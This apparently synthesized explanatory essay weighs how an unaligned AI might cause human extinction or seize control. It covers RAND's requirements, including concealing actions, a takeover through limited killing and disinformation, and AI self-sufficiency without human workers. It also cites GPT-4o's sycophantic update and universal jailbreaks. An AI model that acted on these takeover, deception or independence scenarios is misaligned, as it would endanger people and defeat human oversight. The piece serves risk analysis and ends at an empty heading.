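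Warming on this scale would also take time, and people could try to counter it, for example by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. But Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* warns that if another disaster stopped people from replacing the particles, temperatures would climb quickly, and farmers might not know from one year to the next which crops to plant. The article argues that in the worst case, this rapid warming on top of the other disaster could end in extinction.

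Making the planet too hot for people would also harm an AI, because its data centers would become expensive to cool. The heat would still harm people more than machines, but the difference would be smaller than in a plague.

### What it takes to kill most people, and everyone

Many of these events could kill most people, but few could kill everyone. The table lists what would have to be true in each case.

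| Condition | To kill most people | To kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The attack hits the main cities, or the farms and trade that feed them | It reaches every isolated community, or leaves no livable place |
| Duration | It lasts longer than ordinary food stocks, or moves faster than people can respond | It outlasts every shelter and store of food |
| Intent | None necessary, since a war or an escaped germ could do it | Necessary in all three scenarios, according to RAND |
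| The attacker's survival | It can perish along with its victims | It must go on acting after society collapses, unless the damage continues by itself |
| Closest precedent | The deaths of about 90% of Indigenous Americans, by one estimate | None |

RAND concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction without four things: the goal of doing so, control over physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human workers.

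Two of those requirements are questionable. The heat-trapping gas scenario seems to need only the first three, because the gas would keep warming the planet after the AI that released it had stopped running. So an AI that didn't care about its own survival could attempt it.

It is also doubtful that extinction requires a goal of causing it, at least over long periods. RAND's researchers were right that nobody would make hundreds of megatons of the gas by mistake. But ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a highly capable AI could alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and kill people because it is indifferent to them. Most species that humans have driven extinct died in a similar way, without anyone intending it. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and people caused most of the rest through farming, hunting and the animals they brought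 with them.

RAND also examined its three threats mostly one at a time, though it acknowledged that a capable enemy would probably combine them. A disease would not have to kill almost everyone if something else threatened the survivors. If three disasters each killed 99% of the people still alive, about 8,200 would remain. The real number might be higher, because remote groups that escaped the first disaster would be well placed to escape the next, or lower, because each disaster would leave the survivors with less food and fewer tools. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks combinations like these are the most plausible way for disease to contribute to extinction.

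For a conflict between people and an unaligned AI, the left-hand column may matter more than the right. The deterrent Shulman described needs only a credible threat to kill most people, and a government would be unlikely to refuse a demand because 820,000 people might survive.

### An AI that already rules

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied to RAND in 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that they were trying to guess the plans of something far smarter than themselves. Its main argument was that killing everyone is the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill a country's whole population.

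The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered, so the Observatory argued that an AI could take control of humanity by killing a similarly small share of people. The AI might also spread false stories until people didn't resist, or hire people to do whatever it needed. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

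One commenter objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have begun by naming a strategy that would work. The commenter added that RAND had deliberately considered only methods of extinction, so replying with a scenario about loss of control unfairly changed the question. The Observatory's author answered that control makes extinction easier by definition. The author argued that a ruler can order part of a population to kill the rest, as happened in past genocides with simple weapons, and that an AI that had taken power would have billions of years to finish.

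Both examples differ from an attempt to kill everyone. The Dutch surrendered because they expected to live under occupation, and people who knew that the victor meant to kill them all would have much less reason to give up. The killers in past genocides expected to survive. In an attempt to kill everyone, any human killers would eventually be victims too, so the AI would have to deceive them to the end or use machines.

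A ruler might not need killers, though. If it kept births low enough for the population to shrink by 1% a year, 8.2 billion people would fall to fewer than 5,000 in about 1,400 years. The ruler would have to stay in control for fifty generations without a successful revolt. The Observatory claims that humans who lost control would probably not regain it, but this is an assumption. It is more plausible if the ruler doesn't age or die than if the rulers are a human dynasty.

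The Observatory's reply makes RAND's findings about each method less reassuring, though it doesn't refute them. RAND's four requirements describe how hard it would be for an AI to wipe out a world that could still resist. An AI that had already taken power would control physical systems and have little left to hide. It could also meet the self-sufficiency requirement gradually, rather than in the middle of a collapse.

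## What AI systems need to keep running without people

RAND researchers listed the ability to run without human workers among the four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. No AI system has that ability today. A running model depends on power plants, cooling equipment, spare parts, networks, chip factories and mines, all of which depend on human workers. If those workers disappeared, some of these would stop within a day and others would last for years.

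Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a test for when AI systems will no longer depend on people. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every person to die suddenly, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using whatever chips, robots, power plants and factories it had.

To be self-sufficient, AI systems would have to grow as well as stay switched on. To stay on, Cotra wrote, they would have to repair and eventually replace their equipment, probably by operating large numbers of robots. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient to fit more copies on the same chips. Later they would need to mine quartz, make and etch silicon wafers, and construct new buildings and power plants. An AI with all these skills still wouldn't be self-sufficient if companies had left people to run the power plants and hadn't built the robots.

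The table lists the parts of the chain. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has run the experiment.

| Part of the chain | What would probably fail first without people | When |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel supply to coal and gas plants | Within a day |
| Backup power | Diesel in the generators' tanks | One to three days after the grid fails |
| Cooling | Mains water, then clogged filters and worn pumps | Days for the water, months for the rest |
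| Servers | Loose connections, memory faults, dead power supplies | Hours for the first in a large cluster, years for most |
| Networks | Batteries at relay stations, then damaged cables | Hours for the batteries, months or years for the cables |
| Chip factories | Unfinished wafers, which spoil when the power stops | Minutes |
| Lithography machines | Alignment, and parts that technicians replace regularly | Days to weeks |
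| Mines | Digging stops at once, and some pits then flood | Weeks to months for flooding |
| Technicians' unwritten skills | Everything nobody had recorded | At once |

### The first day

Coal plants need constant attention. The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, estimates that many would automatically shut down and disconnect from the grid within 12 to 18 hours of the staff leaving the control room. According to National Geographic, fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous supply of fuel.

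One plant's failure makes others more likely to fail, because a grid has to produce as much power as its customers use at every moment. When production falls short, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the shortage gets worse. This nearly happened in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and froze equipment at power plants. According to *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022), the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, before operators had cut off enough customers. It stayed there for more than four minutes, and many more generators would have disconnected if it had stayed there for nine.

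Nuclear plants can go about 500 days between refuelings, and The Straight Dope reports that they would probably run unattended for quite a bit longer than coal plants. But a reactor normally shuts down when the grid around it collapses, so most would not run that long. Some hydroelectric dams might run for weeks or months.

These estimates assume that control rooms are empty, but an AI might be running them. It could monitor the equipment, cut power to buildings no longer in use, and shut down most of the grid in an orderly way to keep one part running. Coal plants often store enough fuel for a month or more, but people or robots would have to drive the bulldozers that push the coal toward the boiler and clear the jams. An AI without robots might therefore gain days or weeks by managing the grid, but not years.

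Cooling and networks depend on electricity too. Many data centers are cooled with mains water, which has to be pumped. Network equipment inside the buildings is fairly reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, or about 0.7% a year, and that the rate of serious faults in the switches was 0.051% a month. Long-distance cables are more exposed. Repair ships fix 150 to 200 faults in undersea cables each year, most of them caused by anchors and fishing gear. Without people there would be fewer faults, but nobody to repair them.

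### How often AI chips fail

Companies publish failure rates mostly for training, when thousands of chips work in sync on one model and a single fault can stop them all. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, a 2026 paper on computer reliability, recounts that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, or about one every three hours. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, put the average time between failures in a cluster of 100,000 chips at 15 to 18 minutes.

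Large clusters can have frequent failures even when each part is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 network links that each last five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so a link fails somewhere in the cluster about every 26 minutes on average.

New equipment is less reliable. According to *SIGMA* (2025), a cluster of more than 1,600 newly installed AI chips averaged 5.52 disruptions a day.

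Running a finished model doesn't take 16,384 chips, though. If Meta's interruptions were spread evenly over its chips, each chip would have caused one every 5.8 years, and a server with eight of them would run for about nine months between interruptions. An AI population that only had to keep its copies running would therefore lose copies slowly, but it might struggle to train a successor.

Many interruptions can also be fixed without new parts. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied errors on 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The machines holding the chips were available 99.5% of the time, averaging about seven minutes of downtime a day. The worst faults needed a manual reset or a reboot, and one such recovery took 23 hours. A memory error on one chip went on for 17 days because no monitoring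 system alerted anyone to reset it. Software could do much of this monitoring and resetting, and an AI that depended on the machines would presumably watch them more closely.

AI systems also need their broken hardware repaired. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster by cause. Software caused 46%, hardware 41%, and the building or its surroundings 13%. So more than half came from physical faults, many of which would need hands-on repair. IBM had hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many needed repair by the manufacturer. If every such failure permanently disabled a machine, 54% to 78% of the machines would still be working after a year.

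Google already uses AI to diagnose faulty machines, but technicians still carry out every repair. When monitoring software detects a fault, it takes the machine offline, and a series of tests runs for many hours. An AI system then picks out the faulty component from more than 100 replaceable parts and prescribes a repair, which is often unplugging the part and plugging it back in. Wen and colleagues report that at least 95% of the parts it flags are faulty and that it finds at least 95% of the faulty ones. The system cut downtime by 18.3% on one type of machine. If too many repair attempts fail, the case goes to human experts.

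### How long the chips would last

A popular claim is that AI chips last at most three years under heavy use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced it to a post by an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google engineer. The engineer was probably being paid to answer an analyst's questions, which would have given them an incentive to sound certain.

Goedecke found better evidence in the records of Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the best-cooled chips were still working after three years. After six years, over 90% were still working in the coolest positions and a little over 60% in the warmest. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020. Newer chips draw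 more power and may wear out faster.

Companies often discard chips that still work, because new ones do more with the same electricity. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy put the useful life of its chips and servers at five to six years, but this is a poor guide to when they would break. Data scientist David Bader estimates that about 9% of AI chips fail each year (quoted in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?*, 2025).

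At a constant annual failure rate of 9%, an AI population that couldn't make or repair chips would still have 62% of them working after five years, 39% after ten and 15% after twenty. Old chips fail faster than young ones, which would shorten these times, but an AI with no competitors could run its chips cool and slow and keep most of them switched off as spares. It would therefore have perhaps a few decades to learn to make more.

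### Making new chips

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps over several months, in rooms almost free of dust. The process handles interruptions badly. Samsung had to shut its chip factory in Austin during the Texas storm, and production took more than a month to return to normal, even though staff were there and the rest of the world could send supplies.

Production is also concentrated in a few places. Taiwan made about nine in ten of the most advanced chips at the start of this decade and still makes most of them, although its largest chipmaker, TSMC, has since opened a factory in Arizona. The factories that make these chips all depend on lithography machines, which print a chip's pattern onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the type that prints the finest patterns. Each of these machines has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. To make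 the light, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the tin gradually dirties a mirror that technicians must replace.

Mining has bottlenecks too. Much of the high-purity quartz used to make crucibles for melting silicon comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene shut the mines there, and they took weeks to reopen, but the chip industry had enough quartz in stock to continue production. Such stocks would last an AI much longer, because it would need far fewer chips than people buy now.

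So an AI that killed everyone would have plenty of material but very few working skills. Lee thought that even the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip industry without the technicians in Taiwan, because they have knowledge that isn't written down. The old chips would last about that long, so it is hard to say whether the AI would succeed in time.

### Drones over the data centers

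Data centers are spread more widely than chip factories, but unevenly. In 2024, those in the United States used about 45% of the electricity consumed by data centers worldwide, and those in China used about a quarter. AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Each region has at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another so that data can pass between them quickly.

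On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the strikes as part of a larger barrage against Gulf states, which followed the US and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's facilities. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

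The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further harm. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline. Banking and payment services failed (Kahn, 2026). AWS told customers to move their work to other regions and, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), expected a prolonged recovery.

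Chan reports that the attack caused only local disruption, and quotes Mike Chapple, a professor at Notre Dame, who said Amazon plans for the loss of any single data center but could run out of capacity if it lost several in one zone. A model with copies of its weights in a few other regions would have survived.

In a conflict with an unaligned AI, it matters more that the defenses AWS describes, such as fences, guards and cameras, are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop a missile. Chapple also noted that data centers are very large and hard to hide. That counts against Karnofsky's suggestion that a hostile AI could conceal a headquarters, at least if it needed one this large. Aligned AI has the same weakness, because its data centers are just as visible. People repair data centers after a strike, so an AI that couldn't replace those people would be set back more by each strike than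 AWS was.

### One chip, one solar panel, two robots

The arguments so far concern an AI that needs a whole industry, but one participant in an online discussion about AI takeover proposed a much smaller start. In this scenario, everyone suddenly dies, leaving a single chip that runs an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. A solar panel powers the chip, and the AI controls two robots remotely. It uses them to collect another chip and panel, which run a second copy of the AI, and to build more robots from scrap. The participant asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

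Another participant answered that the power grid would collapse within days and the AI's chips would lose power within two weeks, so it couldn't continue any of its building projects. The first participant replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid goes down, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The second participant then conceded that they had missed that the AI was off the grid, and that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "albeit painfully and slowly".

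The concession applies to the story as told, which assumes more than present technology offers. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, several times what one AI chip can hold in memory, so it needs a whole server that draws more than 10 kilowatts. A rooftop solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night. The AI would need at least 125 panels, about as many as six or seven houses carry, and batteries for the nights. Setting this up would be a large job for two robots, but they could find the materials in any suburb.

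The assumption about robots is harder to defend. The proposer pointed out that students have built clumsy remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal, and that one robot could repair the other. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of breaking each day and the other can always fix it in three days. Some robot breaks about every 50 days, and each time there is roughly a 3% chance that the second one breaks before the repair is done. On average, the AI would lose both after four or five years. A third robot would help a lot, so the AI's survival would depend on whether it could build one before then.

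This test is easier to pass than Cotra's. To keep running, the AI only needs to scavenge replacements faster than its equipment wears out. To grow indefinitely, it must eventually make chips, but the proposer thought the human chip industry was a poor guide to how hard that would be, because people had designed it for low cost rather than simplicity. Machines that draw chip patterns with a beam of electrons are much easier to build than ASML's and can print finer detail. They work too slowly for any company to fill warehouses with them, but an AI with no customers waiting might do so.

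The critic had earlier guessed that AI systems cut off from modern industry would need 300 to 3,000 years, or more, before they could keep producing robots. Neither side had measurements to reason from. An AI with one building full of servers, a power source and a few dozen capable robots would have much better odds than the AI in the story. The number and quality of the robots at the start seem to matter most in the argument.

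### Hands, repair and the long tail of jobs

Those robots are also central to the debate between Cotra and Lee. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

Lee bases his skepticism on his reporting about robots. Around 2020 he went to George Mason University to see Starship's robots, boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company is far bigger but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he knows of no breakthrough they needed. Waymo's driverless taxis also work and will take years to spread. He estimates that going from a robot with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion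 cheap, durable ones would take 10 to 20 years. If he is right, that first robot would have to exist almost immediately to meet Cotra's ten-year date.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra pointed out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she suspects these robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If she is right, better software could make a large existing stock of robots useful at once. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which the human hand applies with the help of a great many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not have the sensors to collect training data on touch.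 Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as driverless cars use lasers and radar in addition to cameras.

Lee's other objection was that robots need frequent repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body works for decades. Cotra asked whether one should simply extend the trend if production of adequate robots were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but said a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week would never pay for itself.

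Cotra's trend could reach the tens of millions of workers that she thinks AI needs now, but only if the robots are durable. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output annually, they would be making about 10 million a year after ten years and would have made about 20 million altogether. Nearly all of these would be working if robots lasted ten years, but only about 200,000 would be working at any one time if they lasted a week.

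Lee doubted that automating the remaining factory workers would pay very well, because it would save their salaries without making the machines run much faster. He also suspected that much of their work is fixing unusual problems. Collier pointed to jobs further up the supply chain, where nobody has a strong reason to train an AI for each task. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together. Programmers wrote a separate program for each task when they automated arithmetic and chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from very broad training.

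Google's repair system partly supports each of their views. Its model applies what it learned on old machines to new ones, which made it ready up to four months sooner. It also learns partly from records of which repairs worked, which supports Cotra's view that AI can pick up technicians' know-how. But the system also relied on experts to label faulty parts, which took many months for each type of machine, and it learned to identify the repair needed but not to carry it out.

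### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

Cotra guessed that the human workers might one day number only thousands, assuming there were millions of robots and people filled in the gaps. Lee accepted that an AI population might manage with some people long before it could manage without any. He thought a society in which an AI made the decisions and people carried them out would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. He estimated that it would need tens of millions of workers.

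If 30 million people sustain AI today, automating 99% of their work would leave enough for 300,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave enough for 3,000. Even more people would be needed because of Lee's point about distance. If a mine, a power line and a crawl space full of cables each need a person for one hour a month, one person could serve all three only if they were close together. Lee added that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use bad robots, replace them every week and not need people at all.

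Neither of them had a count to work from, and Cotra said she would want to know how the number changes over time.

### Stages on the way

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes stages by which AI could approach self-sufficiency, based on what an industry produces with and without people. The first is *adequacy*, when machines alone can produce anything at all. Farming hasn't reached this stage. Tractors and harvesters have raised output enormously, but they would sit idle if everyone stopped farming. An industry reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

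A hypothetical factory makes 100 chips a day with both people and AI. It has reached adequacy if the AI alone could make one chip a day, parity if the AI alone could make 40 and the people alone 30, and supremacy if the AI alone could make 105. The parity figures add up to less than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive.

Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole chain from mines to data centers. She thinks research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. She argues that AI systems that good at research would learn physical skills quickly, and production would then mostly be a matter of building enough robots. She expects supremacy in production to come well after AI is barely self-sufficient.

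Adequacy in production is closer to self-sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. If machines alone could make only a few chips while 9% of the old ones failed each year, the AI population would shrink. It might settle at a small size where new chips balanced the losses, or fall too low to run the factories.

It may also be hard to tell when AI reaches these stages. Nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it, and Cotra expects a confusing period in which machines do most of the work and nobody knows whether the last few people are replaceable. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are eager to automate themselves and could buy up slower suppliers. Her argument applies better to AI laboratories than to electric utilities, which governments regulate closely and which keep their equipment for decades.

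### What would show who is right

Both of them named things to watch over the next few years.

| What to watch | Would favor Cotra | Would favor Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Steady measured improvement | Little progress, even with heavy spending |
| General-purpose robot software | Robots cope with unfamiliar objects and places | No real advance in several years |
| Humanoid robots | Numbers rise fast while costs and repairs fall | Few sold, even as other robots improve |
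| Chip factories and power plants | Machines take over more tasks each year | People keep the last few percent |
| People needed to sustain AI | The number falls steeply | It stays in the millions |

The two agree on most of this, but they would interpret the spread of specialized robots differently. Cotra would count any automation of chipmaking or power production as progress toward self-sufficiency. Lee expects robots bolted to factory floors to keep working alongside people who load and repair them, so he would take a boom in such robots without many humanoids as a sign that people were still necessary. He conceded that cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands could still do most jobs if engineers redesigned machines with bigger knobs, and said that a rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong.

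Cotra also wants someone to count all the people and machines behind today's AI, including power plant workers, and work out how many of them it could lose without any effect. Companies already keep some of the necessary records, such as repair logs that could show which faults a person had to fix by hand.

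## Regrowing a population and restoring software

An attack that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 820,000 alive, and the species would die out only if they failed to survive and reproduce. A long grid failure could shut down an equally large share of the running copies of AI systems. People and software recover from such losses at very different speeds and need different things to do so.

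### How small a group can survive

The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive for a stated time. Estimates vary widely. Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation on whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, put it at 100 to 1,000 people. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, suggested a few thousand. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw, in *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated*, simulated 1,198 species and found a median of 1,377 individuals. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, in *Minimum viable population size*, pooled 30 years of published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169.

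The estimates vary partly because researchers choose different time spans and levels of certainty. The figure of 1,377 is for a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. A village with a 1% chance of dying out in any decade would meet that standard but have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Researchers also count different things. Geneticists usually work with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. In an idealized population of size *N*, everyone has the same chance of becoming a parent, and a fraction 1/(2*N*) of the variety is lost each generation, so 50 individuals lose 1% and 500 lose 0.1%. With *M* fathers and *F* mothers, the effective size is 4*MF*/(*M* + *F*). A group of 500 men and 500 women has an effective size of 1,000, but a group of 10 men and 990 women has an effective size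 of only about 40.

In 1980 Franklin proposed that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to stay able to adapt in the long term. According to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, Frankham and two colleagues later proposed doubling both numbers, while other researchers think the original ones are enough. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimate by Frankham that effective size averages about a tenth of the head count. At that ratio, the thresholds range from 500 to 10,000 animals. The ratio would probably be higher in people, since most adults have children and hardly anyone has dozens.

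Small groups face dangers besides inbreeding. Traill, Brook and colleagues argue in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* that a population needs thousands of members to have an acceptable chance of surviving swings in its environment. A group of two hundred people might have enough genetic variety for several generations but still starve in one bad winter.

Falling below these thresholds raises the risk of extinction but doesn't make it certain. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of several inherited diseases, but now number about 10 million.

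Other animals have recovered from even smaller numbers. *Inevitable fates* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) traced 141 bird and mammal species that had fewer than 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950. Thirty-nine have died out, 69 remain below 100, and 33 have recovered to 100 or more. The Mauritius kestrel went from four wild birds in 1974 to several hundred.

Conservationists directly helped 51 species, for instance by controlling predators or moving animals to new sites, and 61% of those recovered, compared with 2% of the other 90. Some of that gap may exist because conservationists chose species they thought they could save. Of the 37 species for which they tackled whatever was limiting the population, only two died out.

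Human survivors could do much of this work themselves by storing food, building shelters and bringing isolated groups together, and any surviving aligned AI could help. But if an unaligned AI had caused their decline and was still hunting them, the survivors might be unable to stop it.

### The first decades after a collapse

Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of three hypothetical catastrophes would die out within about a generation. If half of all people died and nothing else went wrong, she thought extinction exceedingly unlikely. If 90% died in a war that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the planet, she thought it very unlikely. If 99.99% died under similar conditions, leaving 800,000 people, she still thought it fairly unlikely. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

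Much of her optimism comes from the supplies the dead would leave behind. These would last billions of survivors only several months to a year, and she expects a violent struggle over them. Hundreds of millions might live on them for a decade. Even if the catastrophe destroyed 55% of supplies, as she assumes, the scarcest would in theory last 800,000 people at least 50 years. Food would spoil long before survivors could finish it, but they would have years to learn to farm and fish.

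People lived without industry for hundreds of thousands of years, in almost every climate, but they grew up learning how. Rodriguez recounts the Franklin Expedition, in which more than 100 explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. She thinks survival would be easier for modern survivors because they would have knives, lighters, plastic sheets and libraries. She searched a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge that several doomed expeditions had lacked.

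Finding a seal's breathing hole is much harder than reading how to do it. The one to two billion people who already farm to feed themselves are probably best placed to survive.

Survivors are also less likely to all die out if they are scattered. If 800,000 people lived in 80 separate groups, and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 80 would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 45%. With 800 groups of 1,000 people and the same 99% risk for each, it would be about 1 in 3,100.

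These results assume that one group's fate doesn't affect another's, and Rodriguez warns that the danger is greater if it does. For example, if there is also a 10% chance of an event that would kill every group, the risk of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. She left second catastrophes out of her analysis, so her estimates fit a single catastrophe better than a war in which the attacker keeps looking for survivors.

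The survivors might also live in bands too small to last. Rodriguez calculated that if the 800,000 lived in bands of ten, a band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to meet another. She expected roads, rivers and abandoned cities to bring many bands together within a generation, unless fear of disease kept them apart. She spent only about an hour on this question and describes the whole analysis as a first step.

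### Centuries of growth

To grow from 10,000 people to 8 billion, a population has to multiply 800,000-fold. At 2% growth a year, this takes ln(800,000)/ln(1.02), or about 690 years, and at 1% it takes about 1,370 years. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of survivors.

| Survivors | Years to reach 8 billion at 2% a year | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 820 million | 115 | 230 | 2,280 |
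| 820,000 | 460 | 920 | 9,190 |
| 10,000 | 690 | 1,370 | 13,600 |

The world's population has grown by about 2% a year only briefly, around the 1960s, when vaccines, antibiotics and better harvests cut death rates while families were still large. Before industrialization, growth probably averaged less than 0.1%. Survivors would have advantages that earlier farmers lacked. A commenter on Rodriguez's post pointed out that a population half the size could keep the best half of its farmland and oil wells, which would raise food and fuel per person. The Ashkenazi population grew by an estimated 1.3% to 1.7% a year for centuries, but its communities could trade with the larger societies around them.

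Skills would return more slowly than numbers. A surgeon takes close to 30 years to grow up and train, and needs teachers. A town of 10,000 can't support a specialist in everything that an industrial society does. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. Growing from 10,000 people to that number would take about 400 years at 2% a year, and not everyone in the resulting population would be a worker.

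### Copying a file and filling a data center

Software can be copied in minutes, while a person takes years to grow up. One terabyte of model weights contains 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can move it in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. The weights of Kimi K3 would take about 21 minutes. If every site that received a one-terabyte file passed it on to one new site, the number of sites with the file would double every 13 minutes and reach 8 billion in under eight hours.

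But there aren't 8 billion sites with machines to run the model. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, each able to hold one set of weights, and a disaster destroys 9,900 of them. The operator could load the weights onto the remaining 100 within hours, but would then have to wait for more servers, no matter how many backup files it had. One server can work on many tasks at once, so running copies can outnumber servers, but the chips' memory and speed still limit their number.

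Restoring an agent also takes power, its notes and tools, and the decryption key if its weights are encrypted. If a disaster had only cut the power, all 10,000 servers could run again once power returned, but if it had destroyed the chips, recovery would have to wait for new ones.

An AI population could recover from a blackout in days, while a human population that lost 90% of its members would need more than a century. If the industry were gone, people could recover first, because a few thousand of them with seeds and land could begin to multiply at once and stored weights could not.

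### One flaw in every copy

Exact copying reproduces a model's flaws, so an input that defeats one copy is likely to defeat the rest. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a paper on whether very small models can reproduce, points out that an agent that copied its own weights file would replicate without evolving, because the copy is perfect. Children, by contrast, differ from their parents and from one another, which is one reason some people survive almost any epidemic.

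Correlated failures can happen in ordinary software even when the computers are far apart. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

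A flawed update has also spread through an AI model's copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The update reached all users within about two days, and OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the release was complete. Easy copying spread the fault but also made it quick to fix, because OpenAI still had the earlier weights and working servers.

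A flaw that outsiders discover can be harder to remove. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI, describes how the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Developers are making them harder to find. Testers needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another system released six months later.

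A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weakness for all users. If it has published the weights, it can't patch other people's copies. So the wide distribution that makes a model hard to wipe out also leaves old weaknesses unfixed in many copies. A jailbreak makes copies misbehave but doesn't shut them down, though misbehavior might be enough for an enemy of aligned AI.

Operators can limit correlated failures by testing updates on a few machines first and by using several different models. Models from different companies may still share some weaknesses, because they learn from much the same text and run on a few types of chip.

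### Altered weights and deleted backups

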